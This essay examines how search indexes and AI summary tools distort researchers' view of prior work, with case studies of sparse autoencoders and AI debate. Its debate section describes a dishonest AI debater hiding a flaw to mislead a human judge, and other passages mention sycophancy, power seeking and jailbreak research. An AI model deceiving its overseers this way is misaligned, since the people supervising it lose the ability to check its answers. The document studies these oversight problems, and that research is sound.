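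A researcher can measure an index's coverage of forum posts on a topic by searching for the exact titles of 20 relevant posts she already knows and counting how many appear. If none do, recall for forum posts (r) is close to zero, and an empty search of that index is no evidence about what the forums contain. If 12 do, her recall when searching for an idea is probably below 60%, because exact titles are easier to find than ideas and the posts she knows are probably better known than average.

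Suppose the doctoral student gives even odds that someone has already tried her experiment, and thinks that any such attempt has a 60% chance of being only on a forum and a 40% chance of being in a paper. Her academic tool has a recall of 0.6 for papers and finds no forum posts. If it finds no attempt, the chance that nobody has tried the experiment rises from 50% to 57%. If a second academic tool with the same recall, which misses papers independently of the first, also finds nothing, the chance rises to 60%. If she instead follows the first search with a web search that finds half of all forum posts and no papers, and it finds nothing, the chance rises to 68%. The web search helps more than the second academic tool, despite its lower recall, because it covers forum posts.

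Some people have tried to solve the problem by mapping the whole field, often with help from language models. These maps also have gaps and errors. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* asked whether it covered LessWrong posts or only papers. Under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a member of a listed group complained that the titles of the group's three outputs appeared invented, although the links were correct. The entry also listed a critique that seemed not to exist. An invented critique could persuade a reader that someone had already examined an approach when nobody had.

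### The same problem under different names

Some relevant work is in every index but doesn't use the field's vocabulary. *Unintentional AI safety research* gives the example of Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote that won the US championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. Alignment researchers now call this specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. A search for that term is unlikely to find Lenat's 1983 paper. The post suggests having a language model look through technical AI research for such cases. One commenter, who had been doing this unsystematically, recommended Semantic Scholar's tool for finding related papers.

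Research on AI ethics is a larger body of work that uses other names. It covers fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do, while safety research concentrates more on controlling future systems. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same community, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

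Co-authorship is only indirect evidence about reading, because people can read and cite work by others they would never write with. The study left out preprints and forum posts. The authors are also less divided than their co-authorship ties suggest, since 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

The two communities do share some problems. Roytburg and Miller match transparency in ethics with interpretability in safety, since both concern systems that people can't see into. They also match accountability with scalable oversight, since both concern how people can supervise complex systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which examined 3,555 papers, also found overlapping concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A safety researcher who searches only for "scalable oversight" could therefore miss work on accountability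 and conclude that hardly anyone has asked who should check an AI system's decisions.

The size of the AI safety field depends on which papers count as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's study and agreed with 81.1% of their ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels. It put most of the other safety papers under reliability, which includes work on making models robust to unusual inputs, or under general machine learning, where "safe" and similar words often have another meaning. Roytburg and Miller's labels give 1,882 safety papers in this set, while the stricter labels give about 680. Neither definition is wrong, but someone who wants to argue that safety is neglected can cut the count by almost two thirds by choosing the stricter one.

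Tay notes in *Better AI Search Rubrics* that researchers in a field with unsettled terms have a greater need for tools that can find what keywords miss. The Erdős searches suggest one way to use such a tool, which is to describe the question in full without using the field's label for it. The student could describe a model that admits errors to one person and ask who has tested such a model with another person.

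This will probably work less well in alignment than in mathematics. An Erdős problem usually has a precise statement, so an expert can check whether an old theorem settles it. A study of whether people-pleasing chatbots contradict themselves to different users may or may not answer the student's question about honesty. Two careful readers could disagree about that, and therefore about whether the question is neglected.

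## When an idea looks refuted

Researchers may give up on an idea because someone showed it was false, a repeat of the main experiment failed, an obstacle blocked progress, its proponents moved on, or another method worked better. A short summary can reduce all of these to "it didn't work", although in most of these cases the idea could still be right or useful.

| What happened | Evidence it requires | What it leaves open |
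|---|---|---|
| Shown false | A counterexample, or tests precise enough to rule out the claimed effect | Narrower versions of the claim |
| Failed to replicate | A close repeat of the original test, large enough to detect the effect | Which of the two results was the accident |
| Blocked by a known obstacle | An argument or example showing where the method breaks down | Whether a changed method avoids the obstacle |
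| Abandoned by its proponents | Their own statement, or a record of what they did next | Whether they left because of evidence, cost or new interests |
| Overtaken by something better | A comparison on the same task with similar resources | Whether the older method is better at other tasks |

A retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, doesn't fit any single row. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, counted the reasons listed in notices for about 12,650 retractions. About 27% were for errors or unreliable results, 11% for plagiarism and 10% for duplicate publication. A plagiarized finding may well be true. A retraction means people should stop relying on the paper, but whether the paper's claim is false depends on the other evidence.

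A failed replication counts more against a claim when the new study has more power, which is its chance of detecting the effect if the effect is real. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a replication would wrongly confirm a false claim 2.5% of the time. If the replication has 90% power, its failure lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 9%. If it has only 50% power, the probability falls to about 34%. In the doctoral student's case, the study that contradicts the famous paper would also count for less if it used a different kind of model, because both results could then be right.

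### How rarely citing papers mention the problem

Researchers who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. They looked for words such as "retract" and "withdraw" near each citation, and for references to the retraction notice, then checked the matches by hand. They would have missed warnings worded differently, so the true share may be slightly higher.

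Famous retractions are an exception. In one study that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 38% of citations to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction in 2005–2010, rising to 72% in 2011–2018. Another study followed a single retracted paper and found 23 later citations that relied on its contents without naming it, citing instead papers that had cited it. A tool that compares each reference with a list of retractions would miss these indirect citations.

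Failed replications fare only a little better. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments other teams had repeated. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. (The paper's phrase "cited 153 times less" means 153 fewer citations.) The gap remained after the replication results were published. Of roughly 2,000 later citations of the papers that failed, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

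The study counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Some of the "failed" papers may therefore be right, so citing one without comment doesn't necessarily repeat a falsehood. Readers still need to know that a second team looked for the effect and didn't find it.

Suppose someone reads five papers that cite a finding that failed to replicate. If each paper independently has the average chance of mentioning the failure, the chance that at least one does is about 47%. For a retracted finding, it is about 21%, because only 4.5% of the citing papers in Hsiao and Schneider's data acknowledged the retraction. Language models are trained on this same literature, and much of what they summarize doesn't mention the failed replication or retraction.

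### What models know about retractions

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT 4o-mini never mentioned a retraction when asked to judge the quality of 217 prominent articles. Journals had retracted or corrected most of them, and critics had raised serious concerns about the rest. The researchers gave the model each title and abstract 30 times, producing 6,510 reports. On average, 73% of the articles scored between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

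They also asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true. About two-thirds of its answers were at least partly positive, and it called the claim false in about 1%. One false claim, about the earliest known species of cheetah, was based on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. ChatGPT was more careful with some health topics. It cast doubt on five claims every time, and three of those concerned COVID-19.

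The quality prompt didn't mention retractions, so the model might have left out some that it could have identified if asked. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three models without web access whether 161 of the same articles had been retracted. All had been retracted well before the models' training ended. The best model identified 18% of the retractions and the worst 12%, and all three missed 125 of them. Because these articles had received so much attention, the models would probably identify an even smaller share of ordinary retractions.

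When the models had the full text of articles that no journal had retracted, they wrongly flagged about 0.1% of them as retracted. But retractions are so rare that false alarms can still outnumber correct flags. If one paper in 1,000 is retracted and a model recognizes 15% of retractions, only about one in eight of the papers it flags will really be retracted. A researcher therefore can't rely on a model's memory to tell whether a paper has been retracted.

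Tools that can search the web did better, but not reliably. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. The study asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the retracted article, state whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 handled all five requests correctly for eight of the articles. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are built for research, did so for none.

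This comparison is somewhat unfair to the research tools. A tool passed the two overview requests if it left out the retracted article, so one that searched the literature poorly could pass by accident. The researchers also marked answers such as "heavily criticized" as wrong. Still, a tool that fails to report a retraction when asked directly is unlikely to mention it unprompted in a literature review.

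The information that these tools need about retractions already exists. Gracia found that OpenAlex, the open catalogue of research, correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. But peS2o, a collection of scientific text for training models, contained about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia also showed five models original passages of European law beside their official corrections. The models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage had a date and the correction carried a label, the four larger models chose the correction 99% to 100% of the time. The label practically gave the answer, and an AI model did most of the reading for the study, but the result suggests that larger models will use a warning if a search tool passes it on.

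*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring a system as 1 minus the fraction of its supporting citations that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. A review with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 0.95. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites broadly could score about 0.998 without checking anything, so the score is useful mainly for topics where retractions cluster. The score also can't detect ideas that failed in other ways, since a journal doesn't retract a paper just because someone failed to replicate it or found a better method.

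### Criticism that turns into support

A model can also drop a criticism when it writes. Liu and colleagues had six models replace citation sentences removed from language-processing papers, then sorted the original and replacement sentences by purpose. "Contrasting" citations named a competing method, a contrary finding, or a baseline that the citing paper improved on. They made up 19% of human citations but only 10.7% to 17.2% of the models'. When the original was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting in only 34.6% to 50.6% of cases and was supportive in 12.5% to 31.1%. Supportive originals became contrasting much less often.

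In one example, the human authors had cited a study reporting that language models fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different paper and wrote that language models can show this ability. Both papers exist, so checking the references would reveal no error, but GPT-5.1's version doesn't show that the findings disagree.

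Some criticism was bound to be lost, since the models were given only the sentences on either side of the gap and had to guess the authors' opinion. The drop in the overall share of critical citations is better evidence of bias, because unbiased guessing would have changed individual sentences without making criticism rarer. In smaller tests with GPT-5.1, neither more context nor live web search restored the missing criticism. People who read a sample found the same shift. But many contrasting citations only say that a new method beats an old one, so the study measures a general loss of critical tone, not the number of refutations that models miss.

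The work the models cited for contrast was also 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work humans cited for the same purpose. A reader might therefore learn of an early objection but miss a recent one.

### Systems that look for contradictions

Some researchers have built systems to find disagreements between papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, PaperQA2, an agent from the research nonprofit FutureHouse. PaperQA2 extracted the claims in 93 biology papers and checked each against the rest of the literature. It found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them, or about 1.6 per paper. The 70% figure doesn't measure how many contradictions the system missed.

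Measuring how many contradictions a system misses requires knowing in advance where they are. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) therefore plants them, using a model to make a small edit to a paper so that it conflicts with a paper it cites. The edited passage must read naturally, so a system can find the conflict only by comparing the two papers. A careful reviewer does much the same when checking a citation, although real disagreements are often less clear-cut than a planted error.

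Contradictions are harder for models to find in long texts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models missed most of the contradictions that a human evaluator had found within single cancer-research papers. When they received only the relevant sections, GPT-5 found 12 of 13 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11. The study attributes the earlier failures to limits on how much text the models could handle. But selecting those sections also showed the models roughly where to look, and a researcher who doesn't already know of a contradiction can't do that.

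An AI search tool may find sources on both sides of a disagreement and still not mention the disagreement in its answer. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how well answers reflect contradictions among their source documents, and cites earlier work in which leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered too confidently.

Even with a perfect detector, a researcher would still have to work out what a contradiction means. Two papers can report different results because one is wrong or because they studied different things. Some of the most important bad news doesn't contradict earlier work at all, such as a team's decision to stop using a method that others found promising. Two cases from AI alignment show how this can mislead a reader.

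### The case of sparse autoencoders

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers can't tell what the model is representing just by looking at the numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few recognizable features chosen from a large set.

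Call the list of activations x. The autoencoder gives each feature i a strength fᵢ, which is zero for most features, and multiplies it by that feature's own pattern of activations, dᵢ. The sum of these products is its reconstruction, x̂. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are usually easier to interpret, but a worse reconstruction.

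In early work, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split 512 neurons of a tiny model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language (*Towards Monosemanticity*). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it enough, the model described itself as the bridge. Others responded to deception or insecure code, which raised hopes that developers could use features to detect and control dangerous behavior.

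In early 2025 several teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tested them on 113 classification datasets and found no consistent advantage. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, found that features from models with random weights, which had learned nothing, got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, though this result doesn't show that the features in trained models are meaningless.

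The best-known criticism of sparse autoencoders came in March 2025 from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests it hadn't seen in training. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on the kinds of requests they were trained on but clearly worse on new kinds. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

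The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. In terms of the earlier table, a better method had overtaken sparse autoencoders on one task, and one group of proponents had partly abandoned them. Nobody had failed to replicate the Golden Gate Bridge result. The team also said it didn't consider the method useless and had found it helpful for spotting faults in datasets.

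Researchers who replied mostly accepted the comparisons but disputed how far they applied. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that earlier tests of control had used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the input and others affect the output, and choosing the second kind improved results two- to threefold. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argued that most of the negative results came from tasks in which researchers already knew what they were looking for. Training a probe for harmful intent requires labeled examples of it, but an autoencoder doesn't need labels, so it can reveal something that nobody thought to look for.

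Later work supports this distinction. The OpenAI researchers who reproduced emergent misalignment used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model before and after the harmful training. They found a feature linked to toxic characters in fiction and other text. Turning it up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down reduced misbehavior in the harmfully trained model. They could hardly have trained a probe for this feature in advance, because they didn't know it mattered. But the example doesn't show that only an autoencoder could have found it.

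A summary that missed the criticism might read, "Sparse autoencoders reveal the concepts inside large models and let developers detect and control dangerous behavior." A student who believed this might build a detector from autoencoder features without trying a linear probe, which would need fewer resources and probably work better. A summary that missed the replies might read, "Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders don't work and has dropped them." If she believed this one instead, she might have no way to find out why a model behaves strangely when she has no hypothesis to test.

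The error she encounters depends partly on the tool she uses. An index of papers might not cover DeepMind's report, which was a forum post, but Kantamneni and colleagues published their criticism as a paper. A tool that favors older and highly cited work would tend to return the results from 2023 and 2024 and miss both the criticism and the replies.

### The case of AI debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. The judge doesn't have to check the whole argument, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Suppose one side's case has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If the honest debater keeps pointing to the half that contains the error, ten rounds will narrow the dispute to a single step, which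 the judge can check.

In theory, the proposal would let a judge with limited computing time settle any question in a class called PSPACE, if the debaters were perfect. That class is believed to be far larger than what the judge could settle alone or by checking one side's proof. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when two debaters chose them.

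The 1,000-step example assumes that the honest debater knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano, who had been testing debate with people as the debaters, explained why this assumption can fail in the forum post *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but has to guess each time which half contains the flaw. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in 1,000. The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because a dishonest debater could then dismiss correct arguments that are equally long.

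This showed that honesty wasn't always a winning strategy under the existing rules. It didn't refute debate, which might still work on some questions or under different rules. Khan, Hughes and colleagues later had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. Debaters could settle many of these questions by quoting a passage, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about long arguments with hidden flaws.

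Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed new rules for debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the flaw. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

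In a simplified version of the 1,000-step example, the estimator gives every step a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false step either, so it can't find an estimate that is badly wrong. But if the steps were independent, the chance that all 1,000 hold would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. That is too low to establish the conclusion, so the dishonest argument fails even though nobody has found the error.

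The same arithmetic would defeat a correct argument in which all 1,000 steps are essential. The prover could object that each estimate should be 100%, but a difference of 0.1 percentage points is too small to win on. The proof therefore assumes that the true answer has a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument based on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable, but a long chain of deductions may not be. The proof also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and it applies to debaters using the best strategies available, which training may not produce.

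| Works that the tool finds | What the summary might say |
|---|---|
| The 2018 proposal | Debate lets people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, because lies are harder to defend than the truth. |
| The proposal and the 2020 post | Debate fails because a dishonest system can hide a flaw where its opponent can't find it. |
| All three | An obstacle blocks the original form of debate. New rules avoid it in theory, if the truth has a stable argument and people judge small claims correctly. |

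A student who read only about the proposal might design a training method that rewards obfuscation. If she read as far as the 2020 post and stopped, she might drop the topic or spend months on a problem that others had partly solved. She would be more likely to stop there if her tool were biased toward older criticism, as the models were in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Even if the search finds the 2025 paper, the summary can mislead her by dropping the paper's conditions. A summary that says "Researchers have solved the obfuscated arguments problem" cites the right source but leaves out the most useful question for her to work on next, which is how many of the questions people want to ask AI systems have stable arguments.

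## How the picture of prior work can shape the alignment agenda

A field's research agenda is the set of questions its members work on. A skewed picture of prior work could shift the alignment agenda if four premises hold:

1. Researchers rely on search and summary tools to learn what others have done.
2. The tools skew that picture in regular ways.
3. The picture affects which questions researchers take up.
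4. Many researchers share the same skew.

The agenda could then shift without anyone deciding to change it, because many people would make sensible choices based on the same faulty information. Evidence is most limited on whether their picture of prior work affects what they choose to study.

### Reliance on tools and on colleagues

Roughly a third of the researchers in Elsevier's 2025 survey seem to have used AI to search the literature, and others may depend on AI indirectly, through review papers. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, found that reviews make up a growing share of publications and show stronger signs of AI writing than original research does. A model that helped write a review didn't necessarily choose which papers to include, but someone who reads only reviews may still get a picture of the field that a model helped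 shape.

Alignment is a small field, though, and its members also learn from colleagues. A student whose adviser remembers a failed experiment doesn't need to find it in a search. The researchers Nogueira and colleagues interviewed also checked the citations AI gave them. But checking the papers a tool cites doesn't reveal the ones it left out, and these researchers often used AI early in a project, to learn the background or see who else was working on a topic. Newcomers have fewer colleagues to ask, so they probably depend on tools more.

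Some researchers start without any review. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* found that 43.4% of about 4,000 medical trials cited no systematic review, although the share citing one rose from 36% to 72% over the period.

### Skews that better tools might correct

The tests described earlier found regular skews toward well-known papers, core methods and uncritical citations. But people also overlook work, and AI search has found solutions to Erdős problems that mathematicians had missed. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that the evidence of narrowing applies to current tools, and that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. Those systems would still miss forum posts that aren't in the index they search.

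### Whether reviews change what people study

Clancy, in *literature reviews and innovation*, calls the evidence on the real influence of reviews "scant". Most of it concerns citations. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, used data on 5.9 million articles to study what happens to a paper after it is cited in an Annual Reviews journal, which publishes invited reviews by experts. They estimate that a paper gets about 11% fewer citations in each year after its first such review, typically because authors cite the review instead. About 30% of reviewed papers gain citations, and the papers that become central tend to connect separate groups of research.

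Clancy describes one of McMahan and McFarland's examples, a 1997 review of climate models. Before it appeared, researchers had cited the papers it covered in three clusters, on regional policy, uncertainty and climate modeling. Afterwards, they cited them as one dense group around a few central papers, including one that had previously received few citations. Reviewers may simply choose topics that are already coming together. McMahan and McFarland found much weaker consolidation in similar groups of papers without a review, but Clancy notes that specialists might see differences between the groups that the statistics didn't capture.

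An experiment with Wikipedia gives better causal evidence. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, commissioned new articles on scientific topics and published a random half of them. The wording of related journal articles moved toward the wording of the published Wikipedia articles. According to Clancy, there were 98 articles, and works cited in the published ones later received 91% more citations than works cited in the unpublished ones.

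A summary can change what scientists write and cite, but it is less clear that it changes what they study. Thompson and Hanley report that a new Wikipedia article on chemistry affected hundreds of journal articles within months of being uploaded. Few chemists could have planned, completed and published a new project in that time, so most of those changes were probably to how authors described work already under way.

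Even brief exposure to a manuscript can affect whom a researcher cites. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) found that inviting researchers to review a manuscript raised their later citations to its author by 12% to 14%. Because these citations were rare to begin with, the increase amounts to about one extra citation a year for every 500 invitations.

Some reviews openly advise researchers on what to study. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* reports that 82% of 2,535 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, recommended research on specific treatments. That figure doesn't show how many researchers followed the advice.

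### How news of earlier attempts redirects effort

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence, from a laboratory experiment on how people respond to the results of earlier attempts. Revealing the value of one attractive project led to fewer breakthroughs and lower payoffs. Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute this to free-riding, in which people leave the risky exploration to others.

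An invented example shows how this can happen. Twelve researchers each choose one of four methods in each of two years, and everyone sees the first year's results. Method A is worth 5 a year. Each of the other three has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing.

If everyone knows A's value from the start, a researcher who is the only one to try another method can expect 3 in the first year and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 in the second, for a total of 9.5. Staying with A gives 10, so nobody wants to explore alone. If nobody knows A's value and all four methods look alike, the researchers have no reason to favor A and can spread out evenly. They then have a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of finding a method worth 10, and their average total rises to about 11.8.

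The information about A was correct, so even an accurate review could narrow a field by drawing everyone to a fairly good method.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in genetics. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases for which early efforts had failed. To test whether the early evidence caused this difference, they used overlaps between human and mouse genes, which make some genes cheaper to study and so lead researchers to collect data on them first. Competition weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

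False signals can also attract investment. Tranchero, one of the economists behind that study, examined how companies responded to research linking genes to diseases. That research prompted investment, but around a third of it went to false positives. Companies without knowledge of the field reacted more strongly and were more likely to make this mistake.

Bad news about prior work can drive researchers away from a field. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, found that articles related to a retracted paper had a lasting 5% to 10% drop in their citation rate, and that new articles and funding in the field declined. Azoulay and colleagues could not tell whether scientists were protecting their reputations or had learned that the field's foundations were weak.

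None of these studies tested AI summaries or alignment researchers. They make it plausible that a skewed summary could redirect alignment research, but they don't show how often this happens or how large the effect is.

### Neglectedness in funding and careers

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of alignment research, and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours have both compared problems by how neglected they are, along with their scale and how easy it is to make progress on them. The usual reason for considering neglectedness is diminishing returns. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on a topic, one more person adds an amount roughly inversely proportional to that number. A newcomer to a topic with ten people would add about ten times as much as a newcomer to an equally important topic with 100.

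Under this rule, a search that finds only eight of the 20 people on a topic makes a newcomer look 2.5 times as valuable as they would be. If the search missed the same share of people on every topic, the topics would rank the same. But suppose two topics have 20 people each, and the search finds 16 people on the topic whose researchers publish papers and four on the topic whose researchers post on forums. The second topic then looks four times as neglected as the first. A funder who relied on an index of papers in 2022 could have made this mistake about theoretical alignment research.

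A tool can also make a topic look more crowded than it is. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) argues that a flood of AI-written surveys could persuade researchers that others have already studied a topic well, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. In the Spanish plume test described earlier, Codex counted 84 in-depth articles where specialists had found 18. By the 1/x rule, that error would make a newcomer look about a fifth as valuable as they really would be.

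When a topic is wrongly labeled "neglected", newcomers may partly correct the error, because they are likely to meet the people already working on it. Wrongly labeling a topic "crowded" or "refuted" keeps people away, so fewer of them will discover the mistake.

Experienced grantmakers usually know many of the researchers in a field and don't need to count papers. Tranchero's results suggest that such knowledge offers some protection. A student choosing a first project, or a funder new to alignment, has less of this knowledge.

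### Literature review in automated alignment research

Automated research systems make it easier to study how reading affects the choice of what to try, because developers can record what an agent read and what it proposed next. The system that Chen and colleagues built to reduce ten alignment failures begins with four "librarian" agents. One covers general safety training methods, one covers methods for the particular failure, one covers its causes and how to measure it, and one covers recent work in neighboring areas. For each method they find, they write a short guide explaining the idea, when it should help and how to reproduce it.

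Five researcher agents then read the shared survey, run new web searches and rank a few candidate methods. Before training and testing a model, each agent writes a short paper on its top choice that cites at least five works. The agents share their results and can add to the survey as they go.

The agents usually converged on one method for each failure. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an earlier paper about synthetic data. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. That is plausible, but it could also be because all five agents ran on the same model and could copy the leading method from a shared leaderboard. On two of the ten failures, they switched to another method when it performed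 better.

Agents that started from different ideas soon converged on similar methods. In a test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests), Chen and colleagues gave teams of five agents five different human ideas. They measured the variety of methods with Shannon entropy, H, which is equivalent to 2^H equally common method families. These teams began at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 families, while teams that shared one human idea began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both kinds of team ended near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

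Rejecting unsurprising proposals produced more novel methods. On a 100-point scale, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new winners did as well as or better than the old ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. In separate audits, the new winner was much safer than the old one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. A more novel method was therefore sometimes, but not always, better than the obvious choice from the literature.

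Wen, Qiu and colleagues had more success with assigned directions in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training. Giving each agent a different, loosely defined direction preserved variety and produced better results faster. The looser instructions may explain why the variety lasted, but the task was also different.

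Other systems let the agent decide more of the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people described only a general area, and agents tended to choose questions for which data and outputs were openly available. During development, changing one sentence of the instructions shifted the agents' topics from computer caches and document retrieval to problems in society.

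*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared ideas that agents generated from the literature with the research people had done. The average match was 0.15, or 0.29 when counting only the best idea for each paper. Agents recovered the broad problem more often than the specific gap, motivation or method. Two human teams might also disagree about these details, but the result suggests that letting agents choose what to study could change the agenda even if they read the same papers as people.

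### Shared errors in a small field

Language models from different companies tend to cite similar kinds of papers, but researchers who adopted AI in 2023 and 2024 moved toward slightly less-cited work. It is therefore uncertain how much the models' shared tendencies affect researchers' choices.

An error does more damage when everyone shares it. Suppose 20 people could take up an idea, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that someone has refuted it. On average, this deters six of them, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are deterred is 0.3²⁰, or practically zero. If all 20 rely on the same summary, the chance is 30%.

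A few independent readers make a large difference. If five of the 20 form their own views and the rest share one summary, the chance of losing all 20 falls to 0.3⁶, or less than one in 1,000. This is a good reason to think conversation among colleagues can protect a field, though it protects less if those colleagues learned about the idea from the same tool, or if only two or three people could take up the question.

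### Checking a literature search

A researcher who reports that nobody has studied a question should state which indexes they searched, when, with what queries, and how many results they examined. Tay warns that the large numbers some AI tools now display are easy to misread. The 10,526 in his JSTOR test looked like a count of matching documents but was most likely the size of a candidate pool, which is less reliable than a traditional count for telling whether a query is too broad or too narrow.

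Combining keyword search with citation following helps because the two methods miss different works. Citation following could have led to the solution of Erdős problem 339, for example, but it would usually have missed the contrary data on β amyloid.

The overlap between the two methods also gives a rough estimate of how many works both missed. Suppose a keyword search finds 30 relevant works, and citation following finds 24, including 18 of those 30. This suggests that citation following finds about 60% of all relevant works, so the total would be 24/0.6 = 40. The two methods together found 36, which leaves 4 missed. Both methods probably favor famous papers, which would make the true number higher.

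A separate search for criticism is useful because few later papers mention a failed replication. A researcher can search for a method's name with terms such as "negative results" or "failure", then look for replies to any criticism they find. For AI debate, for example, the first search should find the 2020 criticism and the second should find the 2025 reply. The evidence that this check helps comes mainly from cases like this one, not from controlled comparisons of search strategies.

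Reading the original papers can reveal conditions that a summary left out and results it misreported, but not papers that the search missed. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* recommends that authors read and understand the work behind their choice of question, and distinguish it from references they only consulted. It also recommends that a named researcher be accountable for each question pursued and have real authority to reject an AI's proposals.

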